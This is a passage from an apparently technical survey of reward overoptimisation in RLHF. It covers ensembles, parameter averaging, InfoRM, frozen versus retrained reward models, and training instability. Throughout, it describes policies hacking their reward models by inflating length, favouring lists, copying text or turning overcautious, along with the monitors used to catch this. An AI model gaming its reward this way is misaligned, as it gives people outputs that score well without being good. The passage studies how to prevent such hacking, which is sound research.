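Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes. An ensemble makes use of this by scoring each response with several models and combining the scores. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

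Suppose five models give response A scores of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and all give response B a score of 0.4:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Lowest score | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.21 | 0.40 |

One model that badly overrates A is enough for A to win under the mean. The other two rules favour B because the models agree about B.

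In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither of these more cautious rules led to overoptimisation. Compared with single models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were reversed. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model had needed, prevented it over 3,000 steps with no notable loss of performance.

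Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For every task, they fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models of each size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar responses. As a policy was trained against one of them, they increasingly disagreed about its responses, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

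Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the first type beat the untrained policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second type and 85.3% for single models. But pretraining several models is expensive, and most developers have only one pretrained model.

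Policies trained with the ensemble still hacked the reward, because all its members rewarded the same features. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

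The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each reward model's error on a response is a shared bias b plus an independent error with variance σ². The mean of k models then has

error = b + independent part with variance σ²/k

Averaging five reward models reduces the variance of the independent part by 80% and leaves b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the ensemble's average reward. If that average is biased, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward.

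Ensembles therefore remove only the errors that differ between models. Low disagreement is not a reliable sign that a score is right, because far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The model used to evaluate the policies can make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when they judged their policies with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preferences, than with a larger model that had.

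### Getting an ensemble's benefits from one model

Running five reward models on every response takes about five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one reward model three output layers that each produce a score. In a gold-model experiment, this avoided much of the decline seen with ordinary PPO. But the three layers share the same underlying network, so their errors probably overlap more than those of separate models would.

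Ramé and colleagues average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores:

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φ₁ to φ_M are the parameters of M reward models, and φ those of the single model that scores the policy. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging works here because all M models start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough to it that mixing the parameters of two gives a model at least as accurate as one would expect from their separate accuracies.

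On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging also delayed the collapse in the separate measure of quality without preventing it. That measure stayed high for longer when Ramé and colleagues averaged six or ten models than when they averaged two.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' parameters is more robust to wrong labels than averaging their scores. Each model memorises mislabelled examples in its own way, and averaging the parameters weakens the effect of that memorisation while keeping what the models have in common. By their account, an ordinary ensemble keeps the memorised mistakes. However, Coste and colleagues found that their ensembles helped most when labels were noisy, which complicates this argument.

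### Removing misleading cues

Averaging reward models can't remove a bias they all learn from the same data, so the training itself has to change. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) identifies one cause of such biases. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, which makes it hard to separate how well a response answers that prompt from features, such as length and format, that could appear in any answer. Matching lengths, as DeepSeek did, addresses one such feature, but developers can match only the features they think of.

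Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant features without listing them. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses a response into a noisy internal code and then computes the score from the code. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − c × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of responses, S the code, Y the labeller's choice and c a constant. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the labeller's choice, and the second penalises anything else it keeps about the responses. This design is called an information bottleneck.

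A bottleneck can remove only information that doesn't help predict the labels. If labellers favour longer answers, length helps predict their choices and can survive the compression. The method therefore addresses accidental patterns better than labellers' systematic mistakes.

It did make the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar data. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the test set RewardBench rose from 64.9% to 68.7%, while accuracy on familiar helpfulness comparisons barely changed (73.6% to 73.7%). Miao and colleagues then trained policies with InfoRM and with other methods, and GPT-4 compared their answers. These are InfoRM's results with Llama 2 7B, leaving out ties:

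| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5% / 13.9% | 63.6% / 7.6% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0% / 17.7% | 49.1% / 16.3% |
| Averaged parameters | 61.1% / 12.3% | 56.5% / 10.9% |

Of the methods compared with InfoRM, the KL penalty did worst on helpfulness prompts and best on harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common. With Qwen2.5 7B, it even beat InfoRM on harmlessness, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%. Penalizing all movement away from the initial policy seems to help where the reward model is unreliable, but to do more harm than good elsewhere. The table may understate how well ensembles perform, since they appear to have been run without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found they needed.

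InfoRM's performance on harmlessness prompts still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues stopped this decline by penalizing responses whose internal codes lay far from those of the starting policy's responses, relative to how much those codes normally vary. The penalty works like a KL penalty, except that the policy can freely change its wording as long as the code stays similar.

The same distances can indicate when to stop training. Miao and colleagues measured the share of responses whose codes would be expected from the starting policy less than 1% of the time. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began. But GPT-4 identified the hacked responses using a list of known problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The results therefore don't show whether the measure would catch kinds of hacking that weren't on the list.

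Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models also make fewer exploitable errors, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. It is harder to predict from an ordinary test how well a particular reward model will last. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, but Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had almost equal accuracy before training and still disagreed afterwards.

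### How recent frozen models have held up

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) finds that, in simple simulated environments, a frozen reward model is enough when it has already learned the true reward from its initial data. In an environment where it had not, the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

Language models show a similar range of outcomes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes training a policy against a discriminator, a model that learns to tell expert responses from the policy's. The discriminator's score serves as the reward. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens over 1,250 steps with a frozen discriminator, compared with 553 to 648 with one that kept learning. By the last evaluation, the frozen discriminator scored the policy's responses higher than the experts' in more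 than 90% of comparisons.

Those runs, however, started from a model fine-tuned on examples, and the starting policy made a large difference. When training started from an instruction-tuned model instead, response lengths stayed close to the experts' even with a frozen discriminator, which still ranked expert responses higher in 57% to 66% of comparisons. These measurements show whether the policy exploited length, and the paper assesses response quality separately.

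Li and colleagues' frozen value model lasted well in mathematics. Its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps in the runs with a pass-or-fail reward. It remained accurate even though the length limit cut off more than a quarter of the answers. With a stricter limit that cut off about half, Li and colleagues refitted the correction for length but left the value model unchanged. The policy then averaged 47.6% on later tests, versus 46.6% for one trained with an answer checker under the same limit.

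The value model failed when the answers became too different from those it was trained on. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished, and only 21% of the answers the reward would have passed were correct. A policy trained under this limit went from solving 5.5% of problems within it to 19.3%, but its score on tests with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The short limit may not have been the only cause of the drop, because that run also used the value model's uncorrected score, which had already made another policy stop reasoning.

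Li and colleagues also tried keeping the value model frozen while using the answer checker's verdict for a random half of the answers. After 300 steps, the policy trained this way averaged 41.3% across four test sets, compared with 41.1% when no answers were checked and 41.8% when all were. These differences are too small to show that the extra checks helped, as expected if the frozen reward was still working.

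## Does retraining on fresh human feedback work?

Periodic retraining on fresh human labels gives the reward model information about the new kinds of response that the policy learns to write, unlike the methods for making a frozen reward model last longer. When developers repeat this retraining over several rounds, they call it iterated or online RLHF.

### The retraining cycle

Each round begins like ordinary RLHF, with training a reward model and then a policy. In the formal version that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives, the updated policy then writes pairs of responses to new prompts, people pick the better response in each pair, and their choices join the dataset for the next round:

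D_{t+1} = D_t ∪ new comparisons

Here D_t is the dataset in round t.

The reward model stays frozen within each round, so the policy can still exploit its errors for a while. But exploiting an error makes it easier to find. In the earlier example, training raised the share of an overrated kind of response from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Only about 20 of 100,000 pairs from the starting policy would contain one response of this kind and one of another, compared with about 430 of 1,000 pairs from the trained policy. People's choices in those pairs could quickly correct the score.

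This correction works only if the policy's responses vary. If training raised the share to 99%, only about 20 of the 1,000 pairs would contain both kinds, and the labels would again provide little evidence about which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic partly remedied this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

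Large developers routinely retrain reward models on fresh human feedback. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process that is rarely finished in one pass. Chaudhari and colleagues call the cycle effective but expensive and slow, since every round needs new human labels. Retraining without people is cheaper but works badly. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a grader learned from its own labels, and each retraining restored less of its agreement with outside judges than the one before.

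### Early evidence

Christiano and colleagues compared gathering feedback throughout training with gathering it only at the beginning. They used 700 labels for each simulated robotics task and, in most cases, 5,500 for each Atari game. The labels came from each task's true reward function instead of from people, so they were equally accurate in both conditions.

Policies trained with only the early labels performed poorly. Their reward models had captured part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour such as the endless rallies in Pong. Since the number and accuracy of the labels were the same, the difference in performance must come from when Christiano and colleagues collected them. In the successful runs they still collected most labels early, and halved the rate each time the length of training doubled. This gave the reward model a good start while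 leaving some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

These policies began by acting at random, so once they became skilled, their behaviour looked nothing like the clips from the start of training. A language model can already write fluently when reinforcement learning begins, so its behaviour probably shifts less during training.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it never sees responses from the latest policy. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, and gathered new ones from the latest policy before training the next version. It trained five versions this way.

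The later versions were better, but this is weak evidence that fresh feedback helped. Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate as the dataset grew, so they might have improved even if all the comparisons had come from the first version. Separating the effect of fresh feedback from the effect of more data requires keeping the number of comparisons constant.

### Anthropic's controlled comparison

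Bai and colleagues retrained on fresh human feedback with models of 52 billion parameters. To measure the problem they hoped to fix, they first split their existing comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues suspected that the reward models had seen too few very good responses.

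They then updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, training new ones each time on the old and new comparisons together. By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons, and they tested the final reward model on held-out examples from each:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 74% |
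| Best of several responses (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly updates | 22,000 | 67% |

The falling accuracy across the three test sets shows that better responses are harder to rank, even for a reward model that has learned from similar ones. All three results come from the same reward model, so they don't show a frozen model becoming outdated. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the labels, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on a sample of the earlier comparisons.

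For the controlled comparison, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the original model. They trained another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources, so that both datasets were the same size. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers talked to both policies and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

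More data can't explain this result, but other differences between the two runs might. A third of the mixed data came from picking the best of several responses, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The reinforcement learning prompts came partly from the same comparisons, so they also differed. Bai and colleagues say the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. Both reward models stayed frozen while the policies trained. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons between better responses produce a more useful reward model, and that the retraining cycle is one way to get such comparisons.

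The final reward model still overestimated how much the policy improved during training, partly because of a distribution shift in the conversations. In training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had already taken part in, while in the tests with crowdworkers, the models being compared wrote every reply. Using the reward model to score the test conversations closed much of the gap between the predicted and actual improvement, but not all of it.

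Fresh feedback can also fail to fix a problem if labellers are asked the wrong question. Earlier in the project, many policies had become so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues doubted that more data of the same kind would fix this, because they had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses in order to explore the models' weaknesses. The data therefore showed what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. They reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended asking for the better response in future.

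### How much should more rounds help?

Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold reward to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d, again measured as the square root of the KL distance, and developers divide this into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. A single round covers a distance of d/k and adds

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k gives the total:

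R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Without retraining, k is 1 and the last term disappears. The predicted benefit of retraining is therefore βd log k. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, these are the predictions for a total distance of 12.2, where the gold reward under a frozen reward model is back to zero:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Predicted gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 0 |
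| 2 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 10.1 |

Four rounds of retraining do almost four times as well as the frozen reward model did at its peak, because each round ends before the policy has moved as far as it had at that peak. Retraining does not help with the losses already included in α, such as slower progress from random noise in the scores.

One of the prediction's two assumptions is that α and β are the same in every round, so a fourth round would improve the policy as quickly as the first. But a good policy has less room to improve, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that its responses are harder to rank. A growing dataset could counteract these effects by lowering β.

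The other assumption is that distances add up, so that four rounds that each move the policy a distance of 3 leave it 12 from its starting point. This makes sense if every round pushes the policy in a similar direction. If a later round reverses something an earlier one taught, the policy moves more without ending up further from its starting point.

The formula also can't hold for a very large number of rounds k, because its infinite slope at d = 0 makes the predicted gold reward grow without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail when rounds become too short, but didn't know at what length this would happen.

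### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the most thorough test of repeated retraining. In each of four rounds, their 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters, optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, and measured the gold reward on 2,000 other instructions. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds.

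The most reliable version trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards shrank each round, and the policy earned more gold reward at the same KL distance. The gold reward fell below zero past a KL distance of about 200 in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth.

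Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version of the experiment. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since two reward models can have similar average scores but score the highest-scoring responses differently. The distributions moved closer together early in each round and apart again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

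Further rounds might not remove the rest. Ideally, the cycle would reach a reward model that stays the same when developers train a policy against it and then retrain it on that policy's responses. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses, but Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition.

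The first round was also a weak baseline. Its reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, about half as many as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance. By the fourth round, the combined dataset had 4,000. A frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the experiment did not include one.

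Another version of the experiment avoided this problem by training each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. The policy still restarted from the fine-tuned model, so the first and fourth rounds had the same amount of data and the same starting policy, and differed mainly in which policy had written the responses. The gold reward was still much higher in the fourth round, especially at large KL distances. This is good evidence that fresh responses themselves help, although this version had only four seeds.

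### Should old comparisons stay in the dataset?

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use old data. Keeping every comparison worked best, particularly at KL distances between 50 and 200. Sampling from all rounds to keep the dataset the same size did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons. Keeping everything means that training the reward model takes more compute with each round.

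Old data can also do harm if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. In the earlier example, the quality of an answer x hundred words long was 4x − x², and the reward model could represent only straight lines. If the policy now writes answers of 150 to 250 words, centred on the best length, a line fitted to those answers is flat, so training doesn't push the policy towards longer or shorter answers. If half the data is instead the original answers of up to 100 words, the line rises by 1.5 points per hundred words, and the policy will start writing answers that are too long.

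Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept all the old comparisons, so a shortage of data probably mattered more in their experiment than a lack of flexibility. This is plausible because each round had only 1,000 comparisons. A developer with hundreds of thousands of new comparisons would gain less from keeping the old ones.

Combining old reward models is another way to keep information from earlier rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or parameters of the models from all rounds was no better overall than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as keeping all the data.

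Old data matters for the policy too. For the third version of Llama 2, Meta trained the policy only on high-scoring responses from the second version, and the resulting model was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward models on every comparison available, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO.

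### Where should the policy restart?

Wolf and colleagues started each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from a mixture given by

start_k = (1 − η) × start_{k−1} + η × trained_{k−1}

Here, start_{k−1} and trained_{k−1} are the policy's parameters at the beginning and end of the previous round, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 means continuing from the latest policy.

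Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from their latest version overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been retrained. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policies' responses had become less varied, which left few differences for training to reward.

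The mixture improved steadily from round to round, but it didn't recover the most severely overoptimised runs and never quite matched restarting. However, restarting every time limits a policy to the improvement it can make in one round of training.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, but continuing did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. However, the rounds in that experiment were long enough for the policy to go well past its peak, and the prediction is most favourable when each round stops before the peak. Continuing might work much better with shorter rounds or early stopping, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the fine-tuned model.

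### Do the results carry over to larger models and real people?

The reward model's size is probably a bigger concern than the policy's, which hardly affected when overoptimisation began in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the 160-million-parameter reward models consistently did better than the 70-million ones, and the larger size greatly helped both the mixed starting point and the combinations of old reward models. If doubling the size can change how the options compare, the advantage of restarting may not hold for reward models hundreds of times larger.

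In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) give a theoretical reason why small reward models could make retraining look worse than it is. The policy's responses become the next reward model's training data, but ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores this effect. They show that the policy can then settle into poor responses with high scores, and that retraining on those responses can reinforce the errors behind the scores. In small neural networks, this was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true preferences. When they corrected for the policy's influence on the next reward model, a 1-billion-parameter language model produced better responses than with standard retraining. The proof assumes that the reward model has a single best setting of its parameters, which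 large neural networks usually don't have.

The simulated labels probably make retraining look better than it is. The gold model labels as consistently in the last round as in the first, while people probably disagree more as responses improve, and they can be fooled.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from human labellers at a much larger scale. It describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between September and December 2024, Meta retrained its reward model three times, each time on all the comparisons collected so far. The following table gives the accuracy of the September and December reward models on each batch of comparisons. "Existing chats" are recorded conversations in which labellers judged responses. In "live chats", labellers talked to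 the model themselves.

| Batch | Existing chats: September model | Existing chats: December model | Live chats: September model | Live chats: December model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| October | 57.2% | 73.5% | 50.3% | 63.1% |
| November | 55.8% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the September model was almost useless on live chats from October onwards. Retraining fixed this without making the reward model worse on older batches. This supports keeping old data when the labelling guidelines stay consistent, as Meta's largely did.

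It is less clear that changes in the policy caused the drop. Accuracy fell sharply in October and then stayed about the same, whereas a drop caused by the policy would probably have continued as the policy moved further away. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The batches may also have differed because users were discussing different topics or because Meta was adding features such as image generation. The cause may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to retrain, but uncertainty about it limits what readers can conclude from the table about distribution shift from reinforcement learning.

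Meta also tested new versions on randomly chosen users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the share of users who engaged with the chats and the amount of engagement per active user. Each version changed several things besides the reward model, and Meta had no version with a frozen reward model for comparison. Engagement is also a different goal from giving people good answers. In a more controlled test, Meta trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones. The latest prompts produced 10.6% more engagement per active user, so fresh prompts seem to help, in addition to fresh labels.

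Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases, overoptimising its reward model despite the retraining. On user conversations, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the policy had moved too far in one round, into responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. It now treats a large gap between the rates on user and internal conversations as a warning, and aims for a new version to win about 60% of the reward model's comparisons, and never more than 65%, before the next round of feedback.

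## Does a moving reward make training unstable?

Retraining a reward model can correct its errors, but it also changes what the policy is optimizing. That change can destabilize training even if the new reward model is more accurate.

Training can also collapse when the task never changes. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that improve at first and then get much worse, and attributes part of the instability to the policy generating its own training data as it learns. So when training collapses under a changing reward, the change may not be the cause.

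### Scores that jump between versions

Preference data don't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so retraining can shift it. Suppose the old model scores three responses to a prompt 1, 2 and 3, and the new model scores them 11, 12 and 13. GRPO's normalisation removes this shift, so the responses get normalised scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with either model.

PPO instead subtracts the value model's prediction from each score to get an advantage. If the value model has learned to predict 2, the old scores give advantages of −1, 0 and 1. After the update, the same responses have advantages of 9, 10 and 11. PPO treats all three as large improvements and makes them all more likely, including the worst.

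Over enough samples this error would cancel out, because a policy can't make all its responses more likely at once. But each training step uses a limited sample, and the sampled responses gain probability at the expense of the rest. The variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to the average squared advantage, which rises here from 0.67 to about 101. Many implementations of PPO subtract the average advantage across a batch, which removes a jump shared by all prompts but not jumps that differ between prompts. Preference data can't rule out these differences, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt.

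A value model can keep up with gradual change. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tested a value estimator that kept learning throughout training. Every 40 steps, the researchers compared its predictions with the results of eight fresh responses per prompt, and its accuracy did not decline. The target moved because the policy was changing. A sudden jump in the reward model's scores would be a harder test.

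Changes in the scale of the scores also matter. GRPO cancels them by dividing by the standard deviation, but some algorithms skip this step, so doubling the scores doubles the update. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that large scores can disrupt training without the division. In its setup, a wrong answer scores −p/(1 − p), where p is how confident the model should be before it answers. The penalty is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.99. Prompts with a high p can dominate training and make the size of the updates fluctuate sharply. A retrained reward model that gives more extreme scores could have a similar effect.

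But division makes small differences, which may be noise, count as much as large ones. Scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, as it usually is in PPO, doubling the scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty's strength.

Another option is to base rewards only on the order of the responses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, reward each response by how many others in its group it beats. They wanted to make better use of reward models that compare responses, but the method also prevents jumps, since retraining the reward model can change the order of the responses but not the range of the scores.

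They contrast this with an existing method that rewards a response according to the probability that the judge prefers it to the current policy's most likely response. That reward changes during training even if the judge is frozen. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is one point better than the policy's most likely response wins 73% of the time. Once the policy's most likely response has improved by a point, the same response wins only 50% of the time. Comparing with a fixed set of responses avoids this.

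### Forgetting earlier failures

A reward model that trains only on the latest responses can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose a policy begins to apologise constantly because the reward model overrates apologies, and retraining the reward model corrects the error. The policy stops apologising, so the next batches of comparisons contain no apologies to reinforce the correction. After a few more rounds, the reward model may overrate apologies again, and the policy can return to apologising constantly.

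The usual remedy is to replay old comparisons, and keeping all of them worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A small sample may miss rare failures. If a failure appears in 1% of the old comparisons, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

People's past choices between two responses usually stay valid when the reward model is updated, but its old scores go out of date. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a system where a language model revises part of the reward for a team of agents during training. The agents learn from stored experience that still carries rewards from earlier versions, and one version may penalise what the previous one encouraged. The changing part was only about 5% as large as the task's own reward, so the paper attributes the instability to the changes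 rather than the size of the added reward. RLHF has less of this problem because it mostly trains on fresh responses, but developers who reuse old responses should rescore them.

The opposite problem is a network that keeps patterns learned from an outdated target. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests partially resetting the network by periodically raising the learning rate to overwrite these patterns, then lowering it to restore stability. The paper warns that speeding up learning this way could also speed up a collapse.

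### Can the two models chase each other in circles?

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each responds to the other's latest change, and they may never settle. A reward model and a policy could behave in the same way. Let x be how much longer the policy's answers are than the ideal, and y how strongly the reward model favours length. The policy writes longer answers when y is positive, and the reward model turns against length when answers are too long:

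x_new = x + ηy

y_new = y − ηx

Here η is the step size. Everything is in balance when x and y are both zero, but these equations give

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

so every step moves the pair further from balance. With η at 0.1, the distance from balance grows by about 64% over 100 steps, while the answers alternate between too long and too short. If the models take turns, with each responding to the other's newest version, the distance stays bounded but they still circle.

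A steady pull on the policy can stop this. If each step also removes a fraction λ of x, the circles shrink whenever λ is greater than η². When η is 0.1, removing just over 1% of x per step is enough. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can provide this pull, but a moving reference provides less of it because it follows the policy.

Human labels also make cycles less likely, because a reward model that learns from them moves towards the same preferences in every round. A discriminator has no fixed target, because the differences between the policy's outputs and real ones change as the policy changes.

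In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained video models stably against discriminators that they kept updating. They attribute the stability to giving the generator only the discriminator's score, whereas a GAN also gives it the discriminator's gradients. In the equations above, withholding the gradients would not be enough to prevent circling, so also training the generator on real videos may have mattered as much.

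They also compared updated and frozen discriminators. In the version with all their motion rewards, updating raised the appearance score from 82.5 to 83.6 and brought the videos statistically closer to real ones, but it lowered the motion score from 89.3 to 87.0. Updating reduced reward hacking in this experiment, but the overall score was 84.8 either way.

Preferences can also be circular, as Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A policy trained in each round to beat its previous version could move from A to C, then to B, and back to A, winning two-thirds of the comparisons every time.

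No set of scores can represent these preferences. The paper's goal is instead a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which in this example means giving each answer equally often. The paper also reports that a model that compares two responses was more accurate on reasoning tests than one that scores them separately (94.8% versus 87.8% with Llama 3 8B). Seeing both responses could make judging easier even if preferences are consistent, so this result doesn't show that people's preferences are circular.

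### Updating after every 64 labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested frequent updating by training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated feedback. The feedback came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Unlike earlier experiments with gold models, they sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the response with the lower score sometimes won.

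They used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. To measure performance, they calculated the average probability that the simulator would prefer the trained policy's response to the original model's on 1,000 other prompts. They compared four methods:

| Method | Responses compared | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the original model | After collecting all labels |
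| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, restarting both models |
| Online | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy | After every batch |
| Uncertainty-guided | The most informative two of 16 by the current policy | After every batch |

The last method adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model to find the most informative responses to compare. Each pair makes its own prediction, and the method selects the two responses on which these predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it selected "positive" and "Neutral". The predictions varied least on "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a choice between those would have revealed very little.

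All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided method did best. It used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000.

Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy, but a small change to the policy's update worked better. For each response in a pair, the update has strength

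p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the labeller prefers that response, and ε is a small positive number they call an "affirmative nudge". If p is 0.73 for one response and 0.27 for the other, the strengths without the nudge are +0.23 and −0.23. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.28 and −0.18. The nudge prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

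They show that the nudge works but don't explain why. When training makes a bad response less likely, some of the probability it loses may go to nonsense. If the training responses came from everything the policy could write, adding a constant to every update would have no effect on average, for the same reason that a uniform jump in scores cancels out. But the responses for labelling came from only the five most likely options for each token (a word or part of a word), so the nudge would steadily move probability away from unlikely tokens.

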